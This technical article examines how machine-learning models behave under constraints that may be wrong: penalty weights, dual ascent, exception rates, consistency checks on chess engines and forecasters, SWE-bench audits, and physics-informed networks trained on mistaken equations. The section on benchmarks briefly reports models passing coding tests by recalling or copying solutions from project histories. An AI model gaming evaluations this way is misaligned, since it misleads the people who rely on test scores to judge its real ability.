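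The designer still has to choose the step size, but a poor choice usually does less harm than a poor weight. Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 400 points and required it to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values as fixed weights and as step sizes. None of the fixed weights brought the average within a percentage point of 70%, while 15 of the step sizes did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked. The step-size method added about 5% to the computation per run in this experiment and under 2% in the sparsity experiment.

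Dual ascent can be unreliable. On the cosine problem, the basic version swings back and forth around 30° or gets stuck at one end, depending on the limit. Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping, which makes the weight respond to changes in the violation as well as to its size. With enough damping, the method found the right answer at every limit they tested. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) notes that dual ascent cannot guarantee that the final model meets the constraint. The general guarantee requires picking at random among all the models that training passed through, and few people would want to deploy a model chosen that way. According to the paper, the final model is fine under certain conditions, such as when the network has many more parameters than it needs.

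### A law that may have exceptions

Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements and recommend penalties for preferences. The belief that a pillow is in free fall is neither a requirement nor a preference, and the aim is to give it as much influence as the evidence justifies.

Their classification experiment happens to show what goes wrong when dual ascent enforces a false belief. The 400 points were split equally between two classes, and the classifier was 99.75% accurate without the constraint. With the constraint, dual ascent raised the average probability of one class to the required 70%, which cut accuracy to 84.25%. That loss may be acceptable if 70% is a real requirement. If it were somebody's estimate of how common the class is, the method would have lost 15.5 points of accuracy to match a wrong estimate. A fixed weight of 1 raised the average only to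 54% and left accuracy at 99.5%. The fixed penalty missed the target because the data could outweigh it, which is what a designer would want if the rule were doubtful.

Ramirez and colleagues mention that a weight that never stops growing is often a sign that the model cannot satisfy the constraint. In this experiment the weight settled at 1.83 even though the 70% figure did not match the data, so a steady weight shows only that the model can satisfy the constraint.

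Part of their argument does apply to uncertain laws. They object that a designer can weaken a requirement by lowering a penalty weight, and that this looks like routine tuning. If the designer instead states how often the law may be broken, other people can check that claim. "We allow the tracker to break free fall in 2% of clips" is much easier to dispute than "we set ρ to 0.7", and a colleague who knows about the shelf could say that 2% is too low.

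This suggests setting the constraint level to the exception rate, E. A model that answered every question correctly would have a violation rate of E, so a level of zero would exclude it. The best answer-time weight in Wang and colleagues' analysis also brings the violation rate to E. If the designer knows E, it seems to be a better target than zero and easier to defend than any particular ρ.

The limit on V still applies only to an average. A tracker that has to keep V at 2% could make all its permitted violations on clips where it lost sight of the pillow, and still predict that the two pillows on the shelf kept falling. The model needs something else, usually labels, to learn which cases deserve an exception.

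The designer can avoid choosing the level by letting training relax it. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) relaxes each constraint during training according to how much it affects the main task. The designer sets a penalty for relaxation, and training relaxes a constraint until the gain on the task no longer outweighs the added penalty. Hounie and colleagues tested this on image classification with several possible invariances, which are rules such as "rotating a picture does not change what it shows". Such rules don't hold for every image, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

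If the penalty for relaxing a constraint is β/2 times the square of the relaxation, *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) gives the relaxation as the constraint's weight divided by β. For example, if β is 10, a constraint whose weight has risen to 0.5 is relaxed by 0.05. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses this method to limit a forecast's error at each future step, where achievable limits are hard to guess in advance.

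Some recent work applies constraints to each example separately, which is closer to the shelf problem. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) does this when fine-tuning language models, and penalizes the square of each relaxation. Relaxing ten cases by 0.1 each then adds a tenth of the penalty of relaxing one case by 1, so training tends to bend the rule slightly in many cases. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) makes the penalty proportional to the relaxation, which has the same effect as capping the weight of each case. Ten relaxations of 0.1 then add the same penalty as one relaxation of 1, and training tends to exempt a few cases and enforce the rule on the rest. This better suits a law that holds almost everywhere but fails completely when there is a shelf.

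The designer now has to choose the penalty for relaxation instead of the level. *Every Sample Counts* treats β as a tunable parameter because the right amount of relaxation is "generally not known in advance". The relaxation learned in training is not an estimate of E either. Enforcing a constraint can raise the loss because the constraint is false, but also because the network is too small or the images are too blurred for the model to satisfy it. And if there are no labels or other task loss that can conflict with the constraint, nothing in training favors relaxing it.

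### Choosing the weight after training

Another approach is to choose the weight after training. *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (Seo, Arık and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepCTRL, a network with one part that learns from the data and another that learns from the rule. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how much each part contributes to the answer and, during training, how much the loss depends on the rule. Training draws α at random, mostly close to 0 or 1, so that the network learns both extremes and can blend them. The user can then pick any α without retraining.

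In the DeepCTRL physics test, a network predicted the motion of a double pendulum with friction, under the rule that the pendulum's energy cannot rise. The researchers chose the rule strength so that more than 90% of predictions obeyed the rule on one dataset, then tested on another. There, 80.2% of DeepCTRL's predictions obeyed the rule, compared with 71.6% for a network with a fixed penalty weight chosen in the same way. Both fell well short of 90%, so a weight that meets a target on one dataset may not meet it on another.

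This study also gives some evidence against relying on dual methods. Seo and colleagues compared DeepCTRL with a method based on Lagrange multipliers. Even when they tuned that method to follow the rule as often as possible, only half of its test predictions did so, and its training was unstable on one group of sales data. They were promoting DeepCTRL as a rival method, but Ramirez and colleagues also found instability on the cosine problem.

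Their sales forecasts are more relevant to doubtful rules, because the rule they used, that raising a product's price lowers its sales, holds for some products and not for others. The best α was higher for products whose sales followed the rule more closely. It dropped from 0.45 to 0.3 when they applied a trained model to products that followed the rule less closely, and it was zero for products whose prices and sales rose together. The best α therefore seems to depend on how well the rule holds, but they found it by measuring forecasting error, which requires knowing the correct answers.

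It may be possible to choose α without labels on the new data, by matching how often the network satisfied the rule when error was lowest on the earlier data. On the first set of pendulum data, error was lowest at α = 0.2, where the network satisfied the energy rule about 60% of the time. On the test data, error was lowest at α = 0.4, where the network again satisfied the rule 60% of the time. Matching this rate therefore worked better than reusing the same α. This is only one result, though, and finding the 60% target required labelled data.

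The same result shows a risk in setting the violation rate equal to E. Energy never rises in a pendulum with friction, so E should be close to zero, apart from the effect of a little noise added to the data. Yet the most accurate predictions broke the rule about 40% of the time, probably because the measure counts any increase in energy, however small. The true energy hardly falls over a tenth of a second, so a tiny prediction error is enough to break the rule. For numerical laws, V and E are only comparable if the rule includes a sensible tolerance.

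Later work has also tried learning the weights from data. *Convex and Bilevel Optimization for Neural-Symbolic Inference and Learning* (Dickens, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does this with two nested problems. The inner problem finds the answer that best balances the network's output against a set of weighted rules. The outer problem adjusts the network and the weights until those answers match the labels. Across eight datasets, this improved predictions by up to 16 percentage points over other ways of training such systems. The weights are then based on evidence rather than guesswork, but this method also needs labels.

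### Estimating the exception rate

People who have labels for a random sample of questions can estimate E from the share of labels that break the constraint, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 2 of 100 labels break the constraint, the 95% confidence interval for E runs from 0.2% to 7%. With V at 10%, the weight that maximises Wang and colleagues' bound could then be anywhere from 0.35 to 3.7. Because too large a weight is dangerous, it is probably sensible to start in the lower half of that range.

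The labels also have to be independent of the constraint. A physicist who believed that single-minus gluon amplitudes are always zero would have labelled them all as zero, so the count would have included no exceptions.

Without labels, data from one model and one constraint can't show whether violations come from errors in the model or in the constraint. A violation rate of 10% could come from a perfect model and a constraint that is wrong 10% of the time, or from a poor model and a perfect constraint. The questions, answers and violations could be identical in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them.

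An upper limit on the model's error rate can give a lower limit on E, the share of answers that are right but break the rule. If a model breaks the rule in 10% of its answers and at most 4% of its answers are wrong, then E is at least 6%. A designer might estimate the error rate from similar tasks where people can check the results. This depends on the assumption that the model does equally well on the new task, which is weakest for unusual questions, where exceptions to the rule are most likely.

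*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) instead takes the constraint as given. It estimates the error rates of several classifiers from the way their answers break logical rules. If one classifier puts a phrase under "city" and another puts it under "animal", at least one must be wrong. The method needs no labeled data, but because it assumes that nothing is both a city and an animal, it counts every conflict against the classifiers and cannot estimate E.

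When several constraints apply to the same questions, people can compare the constraints with each other. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (Yu, Ding and Bach, 2021) does this for rules that narrow down the answer without settling it. In one example, a detector for stripes narrows an animal to tiger or zebra, and a detector for claws narrows it to tiger or lion. A rule counts as correct when the true answer is in the set it allows, so its error rate is its exception rate, leaving aside questions on which it allows every answer.

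In a simplified case, we can calculate how accurate rules are from how often they agree. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and each of three rules excludes one of them. The rules fail on 10%, 20% and 30% of questions, independently of each other and of which answer is true. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of questions. The first and third agree on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. We can measure these agreement rates without knowing the true answers, then use them to calculate the three failure rates. We must also assume that the rules are usually right, because failure rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would produce the same agreement rates.

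Yu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a similar calculation nearly always works for their more general rules, up to the same kind of swap. Adding such rules raised average accuracy on three text tasks by 8.6 points. These results suggest that the estimates are good enough to be useful, although they don't test the estimates directly.

This estimate is unreliable when rules fail together, because it assumes that they fail independently given the true answer. Laws from the same theory often share assumptions, so they can fail together. Suppose the first two rules both depend on the pillow being in free fall, and so fail on the same 10% of questions. They then always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third rule on 66% of questions. From these agreement rates, the calculation gives both of them a failure rate of zero. At E = 0 the recommended weight ln(V/E) is infinite,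 so a designer who trusted the estimate would turn two laws that are wrong 10% of the time into hard constraints.

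## When an answer breaks a constraint, how often is the constraint at fault?

The exception rate E is the share of all questions whose true answer breaks the constraint. Someone reviewing a violation needs to know how often the model is right when it breaks the constraint, which can be a very different number. For example, if E is 1% and a model answers every question correctly, the constraint is at fault in 100% of its violations.

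The figure depends on the kind of constraint, but also on how good the model is.

### Rules of logic and symmetry

The chess tests by Fluri and colleagues use rules that are about as safe as a constraint can be. Leela Chess Zero scores a position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. The tests compare its scores for pairs of positions that should have the same value, allowing for whose turn it is. There were four ways of making a pair:

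- rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights
- swapping White's and Black's positions
- playing a move when it is the only legal one
- playing the move that Leela itself recommends

The first check, on rotated or mirrored boards, used 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns, because such positions are rare in real games. Each of the other checks used 400,000 positions from master-level games. The scores differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of the rotated or mirrored boards, or about 180 positions. Differences that large occurred in 0.03% of cases for recommended moves, 0.01% for forced moves, and even fewer for swapped positions. In 20.2% of the rotated or mirrored boards, the scores differed by more than 0.05.

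If two scores for the same position differ by 0.5, at least one is off by 0.25 or more, though the other may be exactly right.

The recommended-move rule is slightly less reliable than the others. An engine grows more certain as a game nears its end, so its score should drift a little even after a perfect move. Fluri and colleagues estimate this drift at roughly one divided by the number of half-moves left (a half-move is one player's turn), and do not count differences of that size as failures. With 20 half-moves left, the drift is about 0.05. Scores differed by more than 0.05 in 19.5% of positions on this check, and some of those differences may therefore be expected drift rather than engine errors.

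Examining eight times as many positions before answering (3,200 instead of 400) made Leela more consistent, but failures on the recommended-move check fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. A deliberate search can also find more failures than random sampling. Fluri and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and combined the boards with the largest disagreements, and it found up to nine times as many large failures.

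Stockfish, another superhuman engine, may improve more with deeper search. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which applies symmetry tests to language models that evaluate chess positions, describes a replication of an earlier study of Stockfish. The replication again found violations when the engine searched ten half-moves ahead, but Stockfish was much more consistent in deeper searches, on positions from real games, and in different versions of the program. It also found that, for every position, the violations disappeared beyond some search depth.

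We would expect this if the model is at fault, because more thinking brings both scores closer to the same true value. If the constraint were wrong, more thinking should make the model more likely to find the exception, so the violations should persist. Giving the model more time is therefore an easy but inconclusive test of whether the model or the constraint is wrong.

The laws of probability are equally safe as constraints. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo for the probability of an event and, separately, for the probability that it would not happen. The two should add up to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of questions for GPT-4 and 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), puts different checks on a common scale. One of its measures is based on the profit a trader could guarantee by betting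 against the inconsistent forecasts.

Turning a safe rule into test questions can introduce errors. One check requires the same forecast for different wordings of a question. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and Fluri and colleagues checked them by hand but acknowledge that some may describe a slightly different event. Another of their rules is that the men's 100-metre world record cannot get slower over time. It did get slower, from 9.83 seconds to 9.92, when athletics officials annulled Ben Johnson's time after he admitted taking steroids.

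### Experts' rules of thumb

Experts can often describe what a mistake looks like without having a rule that always holds. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned such descriptions into short programs that flag suspicious outputs. For each rule, they drew 50 flagged outputs at random and checked by hand whether the model had made a mistake:

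| Task | What triggers the flag | Share of flags where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Street video | A car vanishes and returns moments later | 96% |
| Street video | A car appears only for a moment | 88% |
| Street video | Three detected vehicles overlap heavily | 100% |
| Self-driving cars | The LIDAR and camera models disagree about a vehicle | 98% |
| Heart readings | The diagnosis changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
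| TV news | A face changes identity, gender or hair colour within a scene | 100% |

LIDAR measures distances with a laser, so its model outputs three-dimensional boxes around vehicles. The program projects these boxes onto the camera image and looks for any that do not overlap a box from the camera's model. The heart rule comes from European guidelines, which require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The rule is partly a definition, since by convention a real change in rhythm that lasts only ten seconds does not count.

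The constraint was at fault in 0 to 12% of the flags. For the two rules about cars vanishing or appearing, every false flag came from the software that matches cars from one frame to the next. The idea behind the rules was sound, but the code sometimes applied them to two different cars.

With only 50 flags per rule, these figures are rough. A rule that is wrong in 6% of its flags would have about a one in twenty chance of showing no false flags in a sample of 50. For the rule with six false flags, the 95% confidence interval for the false-flag rate is about 5% to 24%.

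There are also reasons to expect lower scores elsewhere. Kang and colleagues wrote several of the rules after they or their contacts had noticed the model making the mistakes those rules detect. The TV footage came from segments already known to be problematic. The model that detected cars in the street video had been trained on still photographs, so it made many errors for the rules to catch.

The model was very confident about some of those errors. Among the ten most confident errors that each video rule caught, some ranked as high as the 94th percentile of confidence for all detections. A system that only checks uncertain answers would have missed them. High confidence is therefore poor evidence that the model has found a real exception to a rule, and an answer-time penalty with a finite weight could let the most confident errors through.

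A rule can also be right every time it flags an answer and still miss most mistakes. Kang and colleagues bought 469 labels for the street video from a commercial labelling company and found that 32 were wrong. A rule that the same vehicle should keep the same label caught four of the 32.

Companies seem to write down few rules of this kind. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run such systems. The team had turned its knowledge of the subject into automatic checks in only two of the groups. One team expected about 5% of its model's predictions to be positive. If the rate jumped to 20%, a member said, "something is wrong with our population or something is wrong with the model". The first possibility would mean that the constraint was once true but no longer is.

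When people already know the facts, they can count a rule's exceptions directly. In *Beyond Accuracy* (not the chess paper), Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda (2026) used databases of recorded facts to measure how often those facts contradict a rule in the cases where it applies. Most of their 37 rules about family relationships had almost no exceptions. They included one rule they knew was faulty, "if Y is X's son, then X is Y's father", which failed in 46.7% of cases because X can be the mother.

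Rules that software extracts from data can be much worse. On Freebase, a large database of general knowledge, one such rule was that if one place contains another, it is also that place's administrative parent. The recorded facts contradicted this rule 88% of the time, and they contradicted some other rules every time. Software also compiled the list of incompatible facts, so errors in that list may explain some of these contradictions.

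The same rule can also be reliable for some kinds of cases and unreliable for others. Delplanque and colleagues tested the rule that two French properties of the same type, in the same postcode and year, should have similar prices per square metre. Actual prices broke it 1.9% of the time for houses, 20.3% for apartments and 25.7% for outbuildings. Someone using this rule as a constraint would do better to set a separate penalty weight for each property type rather than one weight for all.

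### Software tests

A test suite is a constraint on code, and a program violates it by failing any of the tests. Developers of language models rely heavily on such tests because a computer can run them without human help. SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability after its release in August 2024, contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. The tests mostly come from the developers who made the original repair.

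In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers screen each of 1,699 candidate problems for SWE-bench Verified, and kept 500. By early 2026, the best models passed about 80% of them, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit to determine whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team verified any issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

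In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed at once. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One original repair had fixed three faults in a mathematics function, but the description given to the model mentioned only one. The tests covered all three, so models often fixed that one and still failed.

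The audit looked only at problems on which a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not the flaw rate for the whole benchmark. If none of the other 362 problems have such flaws, that rate is 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The 59.4% is also not quite the share of failed answers that were correct, because the engineers judged whether the tests could reject a good solution, and a model can fail a flawed test with a bad solution too.

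In the same report, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

This time, an automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks based on each task's instructions, its tests and several models' attempts. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher then made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task, forming their own opinion from the description, the tests and the original developers' solution before reading the filter's analysis. Disagreements went to further review. The engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

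The "broken" tasks include some with the opposite fault, tests so weak that an incomplete solution can pass. The agents' review put 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks in this category, and the engineers put 9.4%. Excluding those tasks, between 23% and 25% of the benchmark has a flaw that could cause a correct answer to be rejected. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, reports a fairly close figure, with 15 to 24% of cases unsolvable because of ambiguous descriptions or overly narrow tests. The agreement is reassuring because OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures.

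Flawed tests seem to be common because developers who fix a fault write tests to confirm that their own fix works, and have no reason to allow for every other acceptable fix. The tests may be fine for that purpose, and they become a bad constraint only when someone applies them to other people's solutions.

### A better model makes the constraint look worse

The SWE-bench figures also show that flawed problems can account for a larger share of failures when the model is better. A model that solves half of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified fails 250, and at most 82 of those failures, or 33%, are on problems the audit found to be flawed. A model that solves 80.9%, the best score at the time of the audit, fails about 96. If it fails all 82 flawed problems, they make up 86% of its failures. The share rises because the better model makes far fewer of the mistakes that the same tests are right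 to reject.

An invented example shows this effect without the details of a particular benchmark. Two models answer the same 1,000 questions under the same constraint. The true answer breaks the constraint on ten of the questions, so E is 1%. The weak model gets five of these exceptions right and gives 100 wrong answers that break the constraint. The strong model gets nine of the exceptions right and gives two wrong answers that break the constraint.

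| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that break the constraint | 100 | 2 |
| Right answers that break the constraint | 5 | 9 |
| Total violations | 105 | 11 |
| Share that are the constraint's fault | 5% | 82% |

Treating every violation as the model's mistake is right 95% of the time with the weak model and 18% of the time with the strong one. This affects training as well as testing. Kang and colleagues used their video rules to correct the model automatically. If a car vanished for one frame, the software filled it in from the frames on either side, and the model then trained on the corrected footage. This raised its score on a standard measure of detection accuracy from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100 without any new human labels. Correcting the weak model this way makes sense because 100 of its 105 violations are mistakes, but with the strong model, most of the corrections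 would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Let E be the share of cases where the correct answer breaks the constraint, and V the share where the model's answer does. The constraint is at fault in at most E/V of violations, because the model cannot be right about more exceptions than there are. With E at 1%, this limit is 9.5% for the weak model, whose V is 10.5%, and 91% for the strong model, whose V is 1.1%. Even a rough upper limit on E can therefore show that most of a model's violations are its own errors. As V falls towards E, the limit approaches 100% and stops being useful.

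The limit is not an estimate, because a model can break a rule as often as the true answers do, but in the wrong cases. On Freebase, the three models that Delplanque and colleagues tested broke the less reliable rules, on average, almost exactly as often as the recorded facts did. But the most accurate of them had the right answer among its top ten guesses only 61% of the time.

The most basic assumption in the invented example is that the constraint has exceptions. If E is zero, every violation is the model's fault, however good the model becomes. Leela's inconsistencies became rarer with more search, but each remaining one meant that at least one of its scores was wrong. The effect also weakens if people fix the constraint as they discover its exceptions.

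A second assumption is that the strong model has improved on the exceptions as well as on ordinary questions. This may not be true, because exceptions are unusual. If the strong model got only one of the ten exceptions right, and its other nine answers wrongly obeyed the constraint, it would have three violations and the constraint would be at fault in one of them. Something similar happened in Delplanque and colleagues' property data, where actual prices of industrial property broke the similar-prices rule 14.1% of the time, but the predictions of GraphSAGE, the more accurate of their two models, broke it only about 0.2% of the time. The model had probably learned to predict something close to the local average, which made it accurate overall but likely to miss exceptions.

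Training can also teach a model to satisfy a faulty constraint, either deliberately, through a large training weight ρ, or by accident, when the model has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. If the model with the 80.9% score also passed 31 of the 82 flawed problems, the remaining 51 would make up 53% of its failures instead of 86%.

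Something similar probably happened on SWE-bench Pro, where the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed about 144. By the lower of the two counts, about 170 tasks had flaws that could reject a correct answer, so the model must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have guessed what the tests required, but it may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A pass obtained this way removes a violation that would have been the constraint's fault, which makes the constraint look better than it is.

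The last assumption is that both models answer the same questions. People tend to give stronger models harder questions, and the models make more mistakes on them. If the strong model made 50 wrong violations on a harder set of 1,000 questions and still got nine of ten exceptions right, the constraint would be at fault in only 15% of its violations. A designer therefore cannot assume that the figure for one set of questions holds for another, even with the same model and constraint.

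## What does training on a wrong law do, and can the training reveal it?

Violations alone don't show whether the model or the constraint is wrong, and on real tasks nobody may ever find out. Physics-informed neural networks allow a controlled experiment in which a researcher generates data with one equation, trains the network on a different one, and compares its answers with the known truth.

### Penalising departures from an equation

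A physics-informed network takes a place and a time and outputs a quantity such as temperature. Its constraint is a differential equation, which relates the rates at which that quantity changes. Software can calculate these rates at any point, because the network is itself a formula. Heat in a thin bar, for example, follows this equation:

rate of change over time = α × curvature along the bar

Here α measures how fast heat spreads through the material. Suppose α is 0.01, and at some point the network's predicted temperature is changing by −0.3 degrees a second with a curvature of −20. The right-hand side is −0.2, so the two sides differ by 0.1. This difference, called the residual, measures the size of a violation, whereas V measures its probability. Training penalises the average squared residual over many points and any departure from the known starting and boundary values.

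Measurements inside the bar are optional, but they matter a lot when the law is wrong. If the true value at some point is 10 and a wrong law implies 12, training with a measurement there minimises (u − 10)² + ρ(u − 12)², where u is the network's answer and ρ is the training weight. Raising ρ from 1 to 10 moves the answer from 11 to 11.8, which shrinks the violation of the law from 1 to 0.2 but increases the error from 1 to 1.8.

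*Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant for Physics-Preserving Constraint Adaptation* (Otchere and Shields, 2026) derives a general version of this pattern. The squared error due to a wrong law grows with the square of the weight at first, then levels off once the law dominates the data. In the example, the error cannot exceed 2.

### A wrong law with correct data

Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026) measured this harm on four problems in *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*. In one, a network predicted how a rubber-like beam deforms when compressed by up to a fifth of its length. The beam's true law is nonlinear, and the wrong law was linear elasticity, an approximation that doubles the deformation when the load doubles and works only for small deformations. The team solved 300 compressions numerically, trained the network on 200 and tested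 it on the other 100.

| What training used | Average error in total displacement |
|---|---|
| Right law and data | 0.046% |
| Wrong law and data | 1.151% |
| Data only | 0.419% |
| Wrong law, learned correction and data | 0.206% |

The paper gives these errors in thousandths, as 0.46, 11.51, 4.19 and 2.06. The error was 25 times larger with the wrong law than with the right one, but still only about 1% of the displacement, which is easy to miss in a plot. The network did much better with no law than with the wrong one.

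The other three problems gave the same ranking. The worst result came from a chemical reaction in which the wrong law left the concentration out of one term. The error was 161% with that law, 0.36% with data alone and 0.19% with a correction. In every case the wrong law increased the network's error even though its data were correct.

The correction comes from a second network, which learns what to add to the wrong law. For the beam, it works like this:

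1. The first network takes the compression and predicts the displacement throughout the beam.
2. Software calculates the wrong law's residual for that prediction.
3. The second network takes the compression and the predicted displacement, and outputs a correction at each point.
4. The physics penalty is the average square of the residual plus the correction, so it is zero wherever the two cancel.
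5. A data penalty measures how far the predicted displacement is from known values at the edges and at 200 points inside the beam.
6. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the total.

The data in step 5 are essential because the second network could, in principle, cancel the residual of any prediction, right or wrong. Without measurements, the physics penalty would no longer rule out any predictions. For the beam, Ma and colleagues gave the interior measurements a weight of 100,000, against 1 for the physics penalty. The method therefore suits a designer who has a roughly correct law and a fair number of solved cases, but it can't help one who turned to the law because there were no right answers to train on.

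A correction can make predictions accurate without showing what is wrong with the law. Ma and colleagues used a second network to correct three wrong versions of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, each with a term missing or added. The corrections reduced the prediction error to about 1%, close to the 0.8% for the right law, but they differed from the true corrections by 19% to 25%. The comparison also has no run in which the second network corrects the right law, which would show how much of a correction makes up for poor training rather than a wrong law.

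The beam results may also understate the harm. The loss includes a term for the energy stored in the beam, and the formula printed in the paper for this energy is the one for the true nonlinear law. If every run used that formula, the networks trained on the wrong law were also trained on part of the right one.

### A wrong law without measurements

Many physics-informed networks train on the equation and boundary values alone. In *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) studied what happens to these networks when one coefficient in the equation is wrong, perhaps because someone mixed up units or copied an outdated value.

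One of their tests is a square box of fluid with a sliding lid that drags the fluid round. The coefficient is the Reynolds number, which is higher when viscosity matters less. Its true value was 100, and they trained networks at eight wrong values from 50 to 200. They counted six of these errors as invisible in the training loss. At 90, for example, the loss was 0.00324, slightly below the 0.00334 for the correct value, although the predicted flow differed by 62.5%.

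The count of six is generous. It matches the cut-off in the pair's earlier paper, *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which treats any loss below 0.01 as normal. Two of the six losses were more than double the correct network's loss, so someone with a correct network for comparison would probably have noticed them. But a designer who doesn't know the right coefficient has no such network. The cut-off would also wrongly flag the 38% of correctly trained networks that had losses above it.

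The 62.5% is doubtful too, because it is larger than the 43% difference at a Reynolds number of 150, even though 150 is much further from the true value. In the earlier paper, the difference was 128% at a Reynolds number of 40 but only 13% at 50. Each Reynolds number had only one training run, so poor training probably caused much of the difference in flow.

The convection-diffusion equation, which describes how a substance drifts and spreads, gives cleaner evidence because it has an exact solution. Wrong coefficients changed the networks' answers by 1.9% to 40% and the exact solutions by 1.5% to 35%, so the networks were mostly solving the equation they were given, and solving it fairly well. The loss did rise here, by up to about four times, but it was always tiny and wouldn't have looked suspicious without a network trained on the correct equation for comparison.

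In the box test, where the true Reynolds number was 400, networks trained on the wrong value of 600 reached a lower loss than networks trained on the correct one. After 25,000 training steps, the loss averaged over three networks was 0.0063 at 600 and 0.0075 at 400. After 100,000 steps, it was 0.0040 and 0.0066. McShannon and Dietrich call this a scaling effect. Raising the Reynolds number to 600 reduces the viscosity by a third, so the same error in the viscous part of the flow produces a smaller residual. This can't be the whole explanation, because the boundary penalties, which don't contain viscosity, were also lower and made up at least 80% of the loss.

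The order reversed when they continued training with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses information about the loss's curvature. The wrong law finished with a loss of 0.00058, against 0.00025 for the right one. McShannon and Dietrich attribute the reversal to the flow at a Reynolds number of 600 being harder for the network to fit. If the real fluid had that Reynolds number, the same training runs would produce the same losses, and the right law would finish with the higher one. Without measurements, the training doesn't depend on what the real fluid does, so the loss can't show which law is true, however thorough the training.

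### Auditing a frozen network

McShannon and Dietrich also propose an audit that finds which coefficient a network learned. It applies to equations of the form A − νB = 0, where ν is the coefficient, B is the term it multiplies and A is everything else. The auditor freezes the network, calculates A and B at many points, and finds the ν that brings A − νB closest to zero overall. This ν is the sum of A × B divided by the sum of B².

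Suppose A is 0.16, 0.29 and −0.15 at three points, and B is 10, 20 and −10. The sum of A × B is 8.9 and the sum of B² is 600, so ν is 8.9/600, or about 0.0148. If the documentation gives ν as 0.010, there is a mistake somewhere. To decide how large a mismatch is suspicious, the auditor divides the full set of points into 64 regions, repeats the calculation on random selections of regions, and measures how much ν varies.

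The audit works well for this purpose. For the box of fluid, it recovered Reynolds numbers of 99 to 103 from networks trained at 100, and 149 to 152 from networks trained at 150 but documented as 100. On Burgers' equation, it wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct networks. Among networks with the same amount of training, it caught every coefficient error of 2% or more, and 9 of 12 errors of 1%. Six other checks, such as comparing several networks with each other, were each unreliable in at least one setting.

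The audit recovers the coefficient imposed in training, which may differ from the true one. If the documentation and the training code both use 150 for a fluid whose real value is 100, the audit returns about 150, which matches the documentation. The audit can therefore catch a clerical error that makes the code differ from the documentation, but it can't show whether the documented value is correct.

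One experiment shows that an error can go undetected if it is made consistently. McShannon and Dietrich used an equation whose solutions become infinite after a finite time, at a particular rate that the designer also has to build into the network. When they put a wrong rate in the equation alone, the residual rose sharply and the audit returned a rate about 45% of the way from the true one to the wrong one. When they put the wrong rate in both the equation and the network, neither the audit nor the residual revealed errors of up to 2%. Mathematicians don't expect the equation to have any smooth solution at these wrong rates, so more precise training might reveal the error.

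### Why a remaining violation is ambiguous

Sometimes the residual stays high however long training runs. This may mean that the measurements contradict the law, but it may also mean that the network can't represent the right solution or that training failed to find it.

In Otchere and Shields' analysis, a wrong law and a network that is too small both leave a residual even at the best available settings. This residual enters the same term of their error formula in both cases, so the formula can't distinguish the two causes.

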